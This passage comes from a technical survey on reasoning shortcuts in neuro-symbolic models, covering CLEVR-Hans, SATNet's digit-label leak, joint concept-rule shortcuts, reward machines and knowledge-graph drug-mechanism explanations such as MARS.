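| Rule | Learned and wrong | Given and right |
| Explanation | Large grey cube and large cylinder | Red light |
| What the image shows | A large grey cube and a large cylinder | A pedestrian |
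| Fault visible in the explanation alone | Yes, to a reader who knows the intended rule | No |

In the first case, every statement about the image is true, but the model wrongly uses "grey" as a reason. In the second, a red light would be a good reason to stop, but the scene doesn't contain one. A reader can discover this only by checking the explanation against the image. Marconato and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2023, noting that the shortcuts in the CLEVR-Hans study occur "even if concepts are high-quality".

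Success on CLEVR-Hans is therefore not evidence that explanations would expose a reasoning shortcut. The extractor had learned from full annotations of every property, and developers of neuro-symbolic models usually try to avoid needing such annotations.

### If the concepts were wrong as well

Stammer and colleagues assumed that the concepts were nearly perfect and corrected only the classifier. Their method could still work with wrong concepts, depending on the kind of error.

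Suppose the extractor swaps two names, reporting grey objects as "red" and red objects as "grey". The classifier would learn "large red cube" for class 1, and the explanation would give weight to "red". A person who marked "red" would remove the unwanted dependence, even though the name was wrong. But a person who knew the training cubes were grey and gave the instruction "grey never counts" would penalise the wrong symbol, and the model would still rely on the cube's colour.

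Correction fails if the irrelevant property is hidden inside a relevant concept. Suppose the concept "cube" responds only to grey cubes. The explanation for class 1 would be "large cube and large cylinder", which is the intended rule. The reader would have nothing to mark as wrong, and the model would still fail on blue cubes.

In the driving task, if the rule were learned, marking "red light" as a bad reason would teach the car to ignore real red lights too. The useful correction is to label the object as a pedestrian and not a red light, which is ordinary concept supervision. If a model has learned both its concepts and its rules wrongly, the person giving feedback also has to work out which of the two to correct.

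### Letting people revise the concepts

Later work lets people correct the concepts themselves. In *Interactive Disentanglement*, Stammer, Memmel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on pairs of simple shapes, telling it only which kind of property each pair shared, such as colour. For each kind of property, the model sorts the images into unnamed slots. A person can then check whether the images in a slot have something in common.

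In two of the runs, circles and pentagons shared a slot. The researchers found this by inspecting one example of each of the 32 combinations of shape, size and colour. Repairing this took far more labelling, because the simulated user had to assign every pentagon in the training set to an empty slot. Before any repair, a separate classifier could identify 99.9 percent of the combinations from the slot activations. The activations of circles and pentagons must therefore have differed slightly even where they shared a slot, so a high score from such a classifier does not show that people can tell the concepts apart.

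*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) learns concepts without labels by grouping similar objects into clusters. A person looks at examples from each cluster and can merge, delete or add clusters. The clusters start without names that could mislead the reader. But naming concepts after training works only if the model distinguishes them. Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview of reasoning shortcuts that renaming can repair a model that always reads one digit as another, but not a model that reads two different digits as 6.

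The study tested revision on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. One misread picture can make a puzzle unsolvable. With five example pictures per digit, the percentage of puzzles solved was:

| Objects differ in | No revision | Simulated human revision | Revision by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 55 | 67 | 54 |
| Shape, colour, size and material | 27 | 45 | 22 |

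GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, described the objects inconsistently and so removed useful clusters from the harder puzzles. The "human" was a program that had access to the correct properties and deleted the clusters that contributed least to predicting them. The results therefore show what well-informed revision could achieve, but not whether people would make the right changes. The results also varied widely between the three trained models, with standard deviations of 16 to 36 points.

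The same study repeated the grey-cube experiment in a simpler form, with one object deciding the class. Accuracy was 99.2 percent on validation images and 79.3 percent on test images. Setting the "grey" clusters to zero and retraining the classifier worked better than penalising its explanations, although the researchers showed this for only one model. This method requires clusters that each correspond to a single property, and not all of them did. In one explanation for "large grey cube", a cluster that counted as evidence contained both grey and red objects, so setting it to zero would also have removed information about red.

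## Odd sums and visual Sudoku: learning the rules along with the concepts

The CLEVR-Hans model learned its rule from class labels and its concepts from annotations. A developer who has neither the rules nor concept annotations could try to learn the rules and concepts together from labels alone, as one early system appeared to do for Sudoku.

### SATNet and the leaked digits

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a neural-network layer that learns logical constraints from examples. The layer builds on MAXSAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables to satisfy as many logical clauses as possible. For Sudoku, 729 variables record whether each of the 81 cells contains each of the nine digits. Gradient training requires quantities that change smoothly, so SATNet replaces each variable with a direction in space. The angle between that direction and a fixed "true"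 direction gives the probability that the variable is true. The clauses are the layer's weights. The user chooses the number of clauses (600 for Sudoku), and training sets the weights to real numbers, so no one can simply read a rule such as "each row contains every digit once" from them.

When the puzzles came as symbols, SATNet solved 98.3 percent of 1,000 test puzzles after training on 9,000. In visual Sudoku, the given digits are handwritten images, which a second network reads and passes to the SATNet layer. This combination solved 63.2 percent. Wang and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 74.7 percent, which is the chance that a network with 99.2 percent accuracy on single digits reads all of a puzzle's given digits (36.2 on average) correctly.

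*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) found that the training code supplied labels for the digit images, although the model had seemed to learn both the rules of Sudoku and the appearance of the digits from only puzzles and their solutions. The model outputs all 81 cells, including those already filled in, and training compared every one with the solution. This is harmless with symbolic puzzles, because the layer copies the filled-in cells unchanged. With images, the output for a filled-in cell is the network's own reading of the image, so comparing it with the solution supplies the correct label. The 9,000 training puzzles supplied about 326,000 digit labels in this way.

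Chang and colleagues removed the leak by leaving the given cells out of the comparison. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over ten runs:

| Form of the puzzle | With the leak | Without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Images | 11.9 | 0.0 |

SATNet could therefore learn rules from symbols, but it learned the digits from the leaked labels. The 11.9 figure is far below the published 63.2 because eight of the ten runs failed even with the leak. In the two that worked, the model solved no puzzles until the network had learned to read digits, and the SATNet layer learned the rules only after that.

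Without the leak, the model could not solve its training puzzles either, so it had failed to learn rather than taken a reasoning shortcut. But the published score did not show where the concepts had come from, and Chang and colleagues had to examine the code to find out.

They also devised a much easier test. The network receives one digit and passes one of ten codes to the SATNet layer, which has to translate the code into the digit's name. When training adjusted both parts in fairly large steps (a learning rate of 0.001), nine of ten runs failed. Smaller steps for the digit-reading network, along with other changes, raised accuracy to 99 percent. Even perfect accuracy would not show that the network's codes match the right digits, because the network can label every 3 as "7" if the layer translates "7" back into 3. All 10! (about 3.6 million) ways of matching codes to digits work equally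 well.

### Grouping the digits before naming them

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, got visual Sudoku working without the leak by separating the task of telling digits apart from the task of naming them:

1. InfoGAN, a network that learns to generate images, sorts the digit images into nine groups without any labels. A smaller network then learns to assign images to these groups.
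2. The SATNet layer trains on the group numbers. A special training objective rewards it if its answers for the empty cells match the solution under some consistent renaming. If the cells it fills with "group 4" are the ones where the solution has a 7, then group 4 is the 7s.
3. Once the names are clear, training fixes them and continues with the ordinary objective.

In the second step the model filled only 22.3 percent of cells correctly, but this was enough to work out the names. The finished model solved 64.8 percent of puzzles, compared with 66.5 percent for the original model with leaked labels, and read 98.9 percent of the given digits correctly. (Topan and colleagues attribute the frequent failures of the original model partly to a bug in its code, which they corrected for this comparison.)

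The method relies on Sudoku's rules staying the same whatever the digits are called. Topan and colleagues confirmed that SATNet solved symbolic puzzles equally well after they renamed the digits. The method also relies on the solutions containing the name of the digit for every empty cell. A label such as "odd" or "stop" contains no concept names, so it could not be used to complete the second step.

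The later steps work only if InfoGAN first puts about 88 percent of the images in the right group, and four of its ten runs fell short of that. InfoGAN groups images by appearance, so the concepts must also look different from one another.

### The odd-sum example

A model can also learn both the concepts and the rules wrongly and still get every training label right. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues illustrate this in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) with the MNIST-SumParity task. The input is two handwritten digits, and the label is 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The training data contain every pair of digits except those with an even digit followed by an odd one.

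Suppose the extractor reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and the model learns to subtract the second reading from the first:

| Digits in the images | Example | Reading | Correct label | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 4, 8 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, odd | 3, 7 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, even | 7, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even, odd (not in training) | 2, 7 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

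The model predicts every training label correctly. For a 7 and a 2, its explanation is that the first digit is 1, the second is 0, and 1 − 0 = 1. Both digits are wrong, and subtraction is not the rule that produced the labels. If the two images are swapped, the model outputs −1, which isn't a possible label.

Like subtraction, the correct rule fits these readings. If the designer had supplied it, the same extractor would get all four rows right, because 0 + 1 is odd. That would be an ordinary reasoning shortcut, with wrong concepts and a correct rule. Learning the rule adds a second source of error, and here the wrong answer comes from the learned rule.

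### Joint reasoning shortcuts

To define the problem, Bortolotti and colleagues describe a model by two functions. As before, α maps the true concepts g to the predicted ones. The second function, β, is the learned rule that takes predicted concepts to a label. If β* is the true rule, the model fits the training data when

β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data.

The model has the intended semantics if α only renames the values of each concept or reorders the concepts, always in the same way, and β is the true rule written in the new names. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training data without having the intended semantics. Its concepts, its rule, or both may be wrong.

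Under this definition, a model that consistently labels 3s as "7" and 7s as "3" has no shortcut if its rule makes up for the swap. This is reasonable, because concepts learned without annotations start with no names. An explanation that displays the swapped names will still mislead people until someone corrects the names.

The count follows the pattern of the theorem for ordinary shortcuts. It adds up all pairs (α, β) that fit the training data and subtracts those with the intended semantics:

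number of joint shortcuts = Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data} − C.

C is the number of acceptable renamings and reorderings. For two digits that the model can rename separately, C is 2 × 10! × 10!, because the ten values of each digit can be named in 10! ways and the two positions can be swapped.

A smaller version of the task uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2, with all nine pairs in the training data and the same reader for both digits. If the correct rule is given, the reader can fit the training data only by preserving every digit's parity or reversing every digit's parity. Four readings preserve it, because 0 and 2 can each be read as 0 or 2, while 1 must be read as 1. Two reverse it, because 0 and 2 must both be read as 1, while 1 can be read as 0 or 2. Five of these six readings are wrong.

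If the model also learns the rule, it learns a table with nine entries, one for each pair of readings. The reader must still distinguish 1 from the even digits, but it can merge 0 and 2. If it keeps all three digits apart, the training data determine the whole table, and the model has the intended semantics. Six readers merge only 0 and 2, and each uses just four entries of the table. The other five entries can contain anything, which allows 2⁵ = 32 tables per reader and 6 × 32 = 192 joint shortcuts in total.

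The published counts also allow the model to swap the two images, which turns 5 and 192 into 11 and 384. (The paper gives the range in the second row as 0 to 4, but the numbers fit 0 to 3.)

| Digits | Ordinary shortcuts | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | about 111,000 | about 127 |
| 0 to 7 | about 262,000 | about 5.4 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

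Most of the difference in number between ordinary and joint shortcuts therefore comes from table entries that the model never uses. Without them, joint shortcuts outnumber ordinary ones by about 16 to 1 for the digits 0 to 7, instead of about two quadrillion to 1. The unused entries are harmless while the extractor stays the same. But if a developer later taught the extractor to tell 0 from 2, it would produce readings for which the model had never learned a rule.

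### When labels determine both concepts and rules

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model with the best possible fit has the intended semantics, including models that spread probability over several readings. The theorem assumes that each input shows its concepts unambiguously and that the concepts determine the label. It also requires extremality, the condition from the parity discussion that spreading probability across concepts with different labels lowers the model's confidence in its answer.

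DeepProbLog-style layers meet that last condition, but the learned linear layer of a concept bottleneck model may not. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on digit addition and found that it met the condition for 95 percent of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels and missed it only slightly for the rest.

Digit addition with all 100 pairs meets the main requirement, provided that one network reads each digit separately. If that network merged 3 and 4, the pairs (3, 3) and (4, 4) would have the same reading but different sums, 6 and 8. The same argument applies to any other two digits, so every digit gets its own name, and the training pairs fill in the complete addition table in those names. Odd sums don't rule out merging digits in this way, because (3, 3) and (5, 5) have the same label.

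### Which models learned the right rules

The experiments compared six designs. Only DeepProbLog received the true rule. The others learned their rules:

- a concept bottleneck model trained without concept annotations, whose final layer has a weight for each pair of digit readings;
- Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns a table of rules using fuzzy logic;
- a version of Deep Symbolic Learning that uses probabilities instead;
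- an ensemble that combines such a learned table with several extractors trained by the bears method;
- a self-explaining neural network, which weights its concepts differently for each input and also learns to redraw the image.

All of them read each digit separately. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers applied the one-to-one renaming that best matched the annotations. To score a rule, they fed it the true concepts under that renaming and checked its answers. The cells give F1-scores for labels, concepts and rules, in that order:

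| Model | Digit addition | Odd sums, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 98 / 99 / – | 99 / 43 / – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 98 / 99 / 100 | 90 / 9 / 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 7 / 52 |
| Probabilistic version | 91 / 92 / 90 | 99 / 7 / 50 |
| Ensemble | 76 / 87 / 67 | 99 / 30 / 36 |
| Self-explaining network | 97 / 80 / 75 | 99 / 49 / 53 |

On digit addition, the bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning recovered both the digits and the rule without being given either, as the theorem predicts. The ensemble did worst. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its design, which sacrifices some accuracy for better calibration.

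On odd sums, every model predicted the labels well, but none learned the digits. Both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning had a collapse score of 0.80, meaning they used only two of the ten digit values. They also classified about 20 percent of the digits correctly after renaming. Both figures are what one would expect from a model that uses one value for even digits and another for odd digits. Such a model uses only four of the 100 entries in its table, so a rule score near 50 is also unsurprising, even if those four entries are correct.

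The self-explaining network avoided collapse, using all ten values, but still identified only about half the digits. Its rule can vary from one input to the next, so merging digits was less necessary.

On other data, too, the models predicted labels better than concepts or rules. On CLEVR scenes with two to four objects and three classes, the bottleneck model and the probabilistic version of Deep Symbolic Learning scored 99 on the labels, about 20 on the concepts and only 1 on the rules. On the BDD-OIA driving task, the bottleneck model scored 62 on the actions, 43 on the concepts and 42 on the rules. DeepProbLog, which was given the rules, scored 69 on the actions but only 44 on the concepts.

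### Good concepts with a wrong rule

Annotating the concepts seems the obvious remedy, and it is the most effective one for the concepts themselves. To see what it does for the rules, Bortolotti and colleagues trained the bottleneck model on the odd-sum data without even-odd pairs, then tested it on those pairs. They compared concept supervision with rule supervision, which feeds true digits directly to the rule layer and trains it on the correct label. The table gives F1-scores:

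| Annotations used | Labels, training kinds of pairs | Rules, training kinds of pairs | Labels, missing pairs | Rules, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 55 | 1 | 47 |
| Rules only | 99 | 56 | 1 | 58 |
| Concepts only | 97 | 88 | 40 | 31 |
| Concepts and rules | 97 | 95 | 97 | 69 |

Without annotations, the model misclassified almost every missing pair. These pairs all have odd sums, and the model can output only "odd" or "even", so it must have labeled nearly all of them even.

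With full concept supervision, the model learned a good rule only for the kinds of pairs it had seen. The rule layer has a separate weight for each pair of digits, and no training image shows a 2 followed by a 7, so the layer has no example from which to learn that pair's weight. The model can read both digits correctly and still conclude that their sum is even. As with CLEVR-Hans, a reader could spot this mistake in the explanation, but only after seeing one of the missing pairs, because the explanations for familiar pairs could all look right.

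Only the model with both kinds of annotation labelled the missing pairs reliably. Its rule score was 69, with a standard deviation of 27 points across runs. That is hard to reconcile with its label score of 97, since the labels come from the same rules. The rule score may partly reflect how F1 behaves when every correct answer is "odd".

Supervising only the rule also fails, because the ordinary shortcuts remain even when the rule is perfect. The extractor can still replace each digit with another of the same parity.

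Reconstruction, the entropy term and contrastive learning are remedies that need no annotations. With all pairs in the training data, they did not improve this model's concepts or rules, even in combination. Contrastive learning did reduce collapse, so the model used more of the ten digits, but it did not give them the right meanings. The CLEVR task has about 86 million possible combinations of object properties. The researchers supervised the rules on at most 500 of them, and what the model learned did not generalize to the rest.

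Bortolotti and colleagues analyse multi-task training only in theory. A second set of labels excludes every pair of concepts and rules that gets those labels wrong, so it can reduce the number of joint shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues conclude in their overview that concept supervision and multi-task training both help but do not remove all of these shortcuts.

In the odd-sum task, suppose the developer also supplies the sum as a second label. By the argument for digit addition, the model must then label every digit correctly, even without the even-odd pairs. But it still has no example showing whether a 2 followed by a 7 should count as odd. A second task can therefore repair the concepts completely but leave the learned rule wrong on unseen combinations. If the model learns the rules, the developer has to include the combinations that matter in the training data or restrict the form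 the rules can take, for instance by requiring that digit order make no difference.

### Renaming concepts after training

Some wrong concepts can be corrected just by renaming them. These experiments find the new names with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching between two lists. It compares the model's predictions with annotated examples and matches each predicted value to the true value it corresponds to most closely. If the model labels every 3 as 7 and every 7 as 3, the algorithm finds the swap, and the developer can exchange the two names.

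After renaming the concepts, the developer can leave the given rules unchanged, because they already use the correct names. Learned rules use the model's private names, so the developer must also change the names inside them. Otherwise, a rule that had made up for the swap would start giving wrong answers.

Renaming cannot separate concepts that the model has collapsed into one. In the odd-sum example, the value 1 stands for all five odd digits. The matching algorithm still returns an answer, perhaps that "1" means 3, which is right for only one of the five. A developer therefore has to check the renamed concepts on further annotated examples instead of trusting the matching.

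A collapsed concept can sometimes be given an accurate but coarser name. If the developer renames 0 and 1 as "even" and "odd", the explanation for a 7 and a 2 becomes that the first digit is odd and the second is even. This is true, and with the correct rule it fully explains why the sum is odd. It would not help anyone who needed to know the digits. The renaming also works only because the merged digits share a property that people recognise, and a value that covered 2, 5 and 8 would have no such name.

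Renaming also requires the extractor to mislabel a concept in the same way everywhere. If an extractor processes both images together and labels a 3 as "7" only when it is next to a 2, no single renaming will correct the error.

### An agent that confuses a pickaxe with a gem

The difference between a swap and a collapse also matters when an agent learns from rewards. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) studied an agent that moves around a small Minecraft-inspired grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent receives a description of its task, such as visiting the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, but isn't told what these objects look like.

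The description is a reward machine, a diagram of states that tracks progress. Each time the agent reaches an object, the machine moves to a new state, and the reward depends on how close that state is to completing the task. A neural network looks at the current image and predicts one of five symbols, one for each object and one for an empty cell. Training adjusts the network until the machine, given the network's symbols, predicts the rewards the agent received. Agents trained this way earned almost as much reward as agents that knew the symbols from the start, and generally much more than agents without a task description.

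High rewards do not guarantee correct symbols. With five symbols there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible readings, and 24 of them predict every reward correctly for the task of visiting the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The three objects can exchange names in six ways, and the gem and the empty cell, which don't affect the reward, can each take either of their two names. Umili and colleagues call such shortcuts unremovable because more experience with the same task cannot eliminate them. Across the tasks they tested, the number of readings that fit, including the correct one, averaged 27.3 for tasks that only require visiting things and 6 for tasks that also forbid visiting some.

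Suppose the task is to visit the pickaxe and the gem in either order, and the network mistakes each for the other. The agent collects the full reward, but its record lists the two objects in the wrong order. If the task changes to fetching the pickaxe before the gem, the agent will go to the gem first and record that it has the pickaxe. One labelled picture of the pickaxe would reveal the mistake, and exchanging the two names would correct both the record and the behaviour.

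But the original task also doesn't require the network to distinguish lava from an empty cell. If the network has learned to label both "empty", renaming its symbols won't separate them, and an agent whose next task is to avoid lava will have no symbol that identifies it.

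## Drug mechanisms: explanations as paths through a knowledge graph

The agent in the Minecraft-inspired task could reach the right object but record the wrong name for it. An agent that searches a knowledge graph avoids this problem because everything in the graph already has a name. A knowledge graph is a network of named things, called nodes, joined by labelled links. Biomedical researchers use these graphs to predict what a drug does and find its mechanism of action, the chain of molecular events that produces the effect. They need the mechanism as well as the prediction so that they can understand the drug and anticipate side effects.

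*MARS* (DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues, 2024) introduces a neuro-symbolic model of the same name for this task. Its graph, MoA-net, contains drugs, proteins and biological processes such as inflammation. Drugs upregulate or downregulate proteins (raise or lower their activity), proteins interact with one another, and proteins participate in processes. A fifth type of link, "induces", connects a drug directly to a process it affects. The graph has 1,622 of these direct links, and the model must predict the ones the researchers held back.

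### A path from cortisone to inflammation

One path in the graph runs as follows:

cortisone acetate → upregulates → glucocorticoid receptor → interacts with → COX protein → participates in → inflammation

Cortisone acetate raises the activity of the glucocorticoid receptor, which reduces inflammation by lowering the activity of COX, a protein that helps to create it. The knowledge-graph path has the right molecules in the right order, but its middle link shows only that the two proteins interact, not that the receptor lowers COX activity. Under the model's rules, this path also supports the conclusion that cortisone "induces" inflammation. Readers can't take that label literally, because the drug reduces inflammation.

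MARS finds such paths by trial and error. An agent starts at the drug and takes up to four steps. At each step, a neural network uses the agent's position and previous moves to assign a probability to every link out of the current node. The agent follows one of these links or stays where it is. It earns a reward if it ends at a process that the drug affects. Its path then serves as the explanation.

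A second reward favours walks that look like mechanisms. DeLong and colleagues supplied six rules for identifying them. Under each rule, a drug affects a process if it upregulates (or downregulates) a protein that participates in the process, either directly or through one or two further proteins. Each rule has a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. A successful walk that matches a rule earns a bonus proportional to the rule's weight. In the final version the multiplier was 10, so matching a rule at its starting weight raised the total reward from 1 point to about 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 points.

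PoLo, the earlier method on which MARS builds, uses fixed weights. MARS adjusts them during training. It compares how often a pattern occurs in successful walks with how often it would occur if all patterns were equally common. If μ is that ratio, the weight w changes by

w · 2α · (μ − 1)/(μ + 1),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. A pattern that occurs three times as often as expected has μ = 3, which raises w by 0.1 percent when α is 0.001, as in the final version. A simple version of MARS counts only complete rules. The main version splits each rule into overlapping pairs of steps, such as "upregulates, then interacts", and multiplies the ratios for the pairs, so a walk that matches part of a rule also counts. In either version, a high weight shows that a pattern helps the agent to collect rewards, which is weaker than evidence that drugs work that way.

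### Predictions that survived a scrambled graph

On the full graph, most of the recorded walks matched none of the six rules. They followed this pattern instead:

drug 1 → induces → process 1 ← induces ← drug 2 → induces → process 2

The agent predicted that drug 1 affects process 2 because another drug that shares one of drug 1's effects also affects process 2. It could follow the middle arrow backwards because the graph includes every link in reverse. DeLong and colleagues call this pattern associative, and they had already questioned such "guilt-by-association" reasoning in an earlier workshop paper, *Neurosymbolic AI Reveals Biases and Limitations in ML-Driven Drug Discovery*. The pattern can give correct predictions, but it includes no proteins and therefore no mechanism. It also can't be used for a new compound with no recorded effects.

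Rules with two protein interactions in a row had consistently low weights, which suggested a cause. These interactions make up 90 percent of the links in the graph, so an agent that enters this part has many wrong paths it can take. DeLong and colleagues suspected that the agent was avoiding high-degree nodes, which have many links, and settling for a smaller but more reliable reward elsewhere. With rewards of 6 and 1, for example, the associative route has the higher average reward whenever it is more than six times as likely to succeed.

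To measure the influence of degree, they scrambled the graph with a procedure adapted for biomedical networks in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* (Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2024). It picks two links of the same type, say from drug A to protein P and from drug B to protein Q, and swaps their ends to give A–Q and B–P. After many swaps, every node has as many links as before, but most of the links are biologically meaningless. A model that relies on pharmacological facts should do much worse on the scrambled graph, but the agent's overall scores hardly changed. Its success on the real graph was therefore poor evidence that it had used any pharmacology.

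Degree can be informative on its own. Zietz and colleagues estimated the probability of each link from degrees alone, as the share of scrambled networks in which it appeared. In 17 of 20 biomedical networks, this estimate ranked a real link above a missing one at least 95 percent of the time. But some nodes have many links partly because researchers have studied them more. When computed from a protein network that draws on published literature, the estimate predicted the results of systematic experiments no better than chance. *KG-bench* (2026) also attributes one graph neural network's good score partly to degree, since the nodes in true drug–disease pairs had 58.2 links on average, against 14.7 in the false ones.

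### Removing protein links

DeLong and colleagues first removed the reverse links, which made associative walks impossible. The mean reciprocal rank fell below 0.1. This score averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, so it is 1 if the right process always comes first and 0.25 if it always comes fourth. They then cut each type of link to about 10,000, starting with links between the most connected nodes, which reduced protein interactions to roughly half of the graph. Scores rose markedly. Finally, they restored the reverse links to see whether the agent would return to associative walks. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank at this last stage:

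| Method | All predictions | Only predictions that follow a rule |
|---|---|---|
| MINERVA (a similar agent without rules) | 0.450 | 0.137 |
| PoLo | 0.387 | 0.198 |
| MARS, counting complete rules | 0.433 | 0.229 |
| MARS, counting parts of rules | 0.395 | 0.535 |
| Counting paths that fit the rules, without training | – | 0.508 |

MINERVA scores best in the first column, but its explanations rarely have the form of a mechanism. When the researchers discard predictions that follow no rule, the main version of MARS ranks the right process first 39 percent of the time, up from 23 percent, so the remaining associative walks were apparently pushing correct answers down the list. Scrambling the smaller graph now lowered the scores steeply, which suggests that degree was no longer the main influence.

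MARS also found the known mechanism for all 33 test pairs covered by DrugMechDB, a database of drug mechanisms compiled by hand by experts. The mechanism for dexamethasone acetate runs through three proteins, and MINERVA failed to connect this drug to the process at all. DeLong and colleagues report this count of 33 only for the smaller graph, so it does not show how much the agreement improved. They allowed 50 attempts per test question and do not report how often the known mechanism ranked first.

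The trimming also made the test easier. It removed test pairs that no longer had a forward path of four steps or fewer, leaving about 100 of the original roughly 320. Every such path in this graph fits one of the six rules, so every remaining pair had an explanation of the right form. The researchers found that testing on 100 random pairs did not raise scores on the full graph, so the smaller test set does not explain the higher scores, though the choice of pairs still could. Since simple path counting scored 0.508, the rules and the trimmed graph probably account for much of the result.

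### True steps, misleading reasons

In the driving example, the model reported a red light when the image showed a pedestrian. But the nodes in a MARS path are labelled correctly, and the links come from databases of experimental results. So the MARS failure is not a reasoning shortcut in the sense of a wrong grounding, though DeLong and colleagues use the term more broadly for correct predictions that a model reaches by unintended means.

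The path is also the route the agent took, but it doesn't show why the network preferred that route over the others. On CLEVR-Hans, the explanation gave weight to "grey", so a reader who knew the intended rule could see the bad reason. No step in a path shows the influence of node degree, which the researchers could detect only by comparing scores on two graphs.

A reader looking for a mechanism can recognise an associative path, but cannot conclude from it that the prediction is unsound, because similar drugs often have similar effects. DeLong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether every associative prediction is a shortcut. In digit addition, researchers can use an annotation to check whether the model misread a 2, but no annotation records why an agent should have chosen a path.

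Their experiment with PoLo shows how a plausible rule can mislead. PoLo predicts new uses for existing drugs, and the rule it used most says that a drug treats a disease if it shares a side effect with another drug that treats it. This seems reasonable, since a shared side effect may indicate a shared target in the body. But when DeLong and colleagues retrained PoLo using only mechanistic rules, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.431, compared with 0.402 originally. PoLo had not needed the rule that appeared to explain its predictions. (The retrained agent could still take such walks, but it no longer earned a bonus for them.)

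### Asking experts

Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, build a preference for less connected nodes into the reward. Their agent, REx, earns more for a successful path if its nodes have high information content, which for a node v is

−log(deg(v)/|G|),

where deg(v) is the node's degree and |G| is the number of links in the graph. In a graph with a million links, a node with 10,000 of them scores 4.6 and a node with 10 scores 11.5, using natural logarithms. The aim is to avoid vague explanations, such as "this drug treats cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer".

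Two life-science graduates rated ten explanations from REx and ten from MINERVA for the same predictions, and they preferred REx every time. Yet on that graph, REx favoured paths through side effects. Its explanation for why vincristine treats blood cancer cited vinblastine, a related drug that can also cause hearing loss, and a gene associated with both blood cancer and another cancer that vincristine treats. Nunes and colleagues found support for these connections in the literature, but none of them describes what vincristine does to a cancer cell.

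The ratings show which of two explanations the graduates preferred, but not whether they would have rejected a path for a drug that doesn't work. Researchers could test this by mixing in explanations from a scrambled graph. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (2026), a review, recommends path explanations because they help readers judge each step. Judging each step would expose a false link, but it could miss a path that is only associative, since every step in such a path can be true.

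### Comparing paths with known mechanisms

Curated mechanisms provide a stricter test than opinion. In *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026) listed the short paths between a drug and a disease, ran a trained network on each path instead of the whole graph, and selected the path with the highest score. To speed up the search, they removed nodes with more than 1,000 neighbours, which they say tend to be less informative, and grouped similar paths. Removing those nodes also excludes any real mechanism that passes through one. They report that the groups closely matched the curated mechanisms in their test, which covered 464 short mechanisms out of the 4,846 in DrugMechDB.

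Agreement with known biology still doesn't establish that the model used that biology. *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents DBR-X, which predicts by comparing similar drugs and then uses a separate module to find the links that mattered. Its explanations matched DrugMechDB better than those of three other methods on 20 examples. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues attribute this to the module's preference for moderately connected nodes. But the module doesn't change the predictor, so this preference can make an explanation more plausible without making the prediction any sounder. The researchers therefore also tested the explanations against the model itself, measuring how much its predictions worsened without the highlighted links and how well it predicted with only those links.

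One example in the paper shows how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for a prediction. The top new suggestion for pranlukast, an asthma drug, was hypertension. No study has tested this directly, but the paper cites evidence that drugs of the same type can influence blood pressure. That influence could raise or lower blood pressure, and only lowering it would help the patient.

### What the scrambling test can miss

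A model can pass the scrambling test and still be of little use for new predictions. Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, applied a similar test to models that score drug–disease links without giving paths, scrambling only the links between drugs and the diseases they treat. One model's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.27 to 0.02, so it had not relied on degree alone. Another model's score, on a different graph, fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. Brière and colleagues caution that such a small drop does not prove reliance on degree, because scrambling may preserve other features of the graph that the model can exploit.

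Both models did very badly on an independent list of treatments for rare diseases. The first placed the right answer in its top ten for 46 percent of the ordinary test questions but only 3 percent of the independent ones, and the second had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.002 on the independent list. The drugs and diseases on that list had fewer known treatment links in the training data. An agent that relies on associative paths would have the same difficulty, because it needs recorded effects or treatments to follow.

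## Concepts supplied by vision-language models

The contents of an image don't come with names, unlike the nodes of a knowledge graph. Instead of annotating images by hand, many developers of concept bottleneck models get the annotations from vision-language models, which are trained on very large collections of images paired with text.

CLIP, the most widely used vision-language model, converts an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The angle between the two embeddings measures how well the text matches the image. A developer can describe a concept in words, such as "yellow beak", and use the match as the concept's score. LLaVA instead answers questions about an image, and Grounding DINO draws a box around each object that fits a description.

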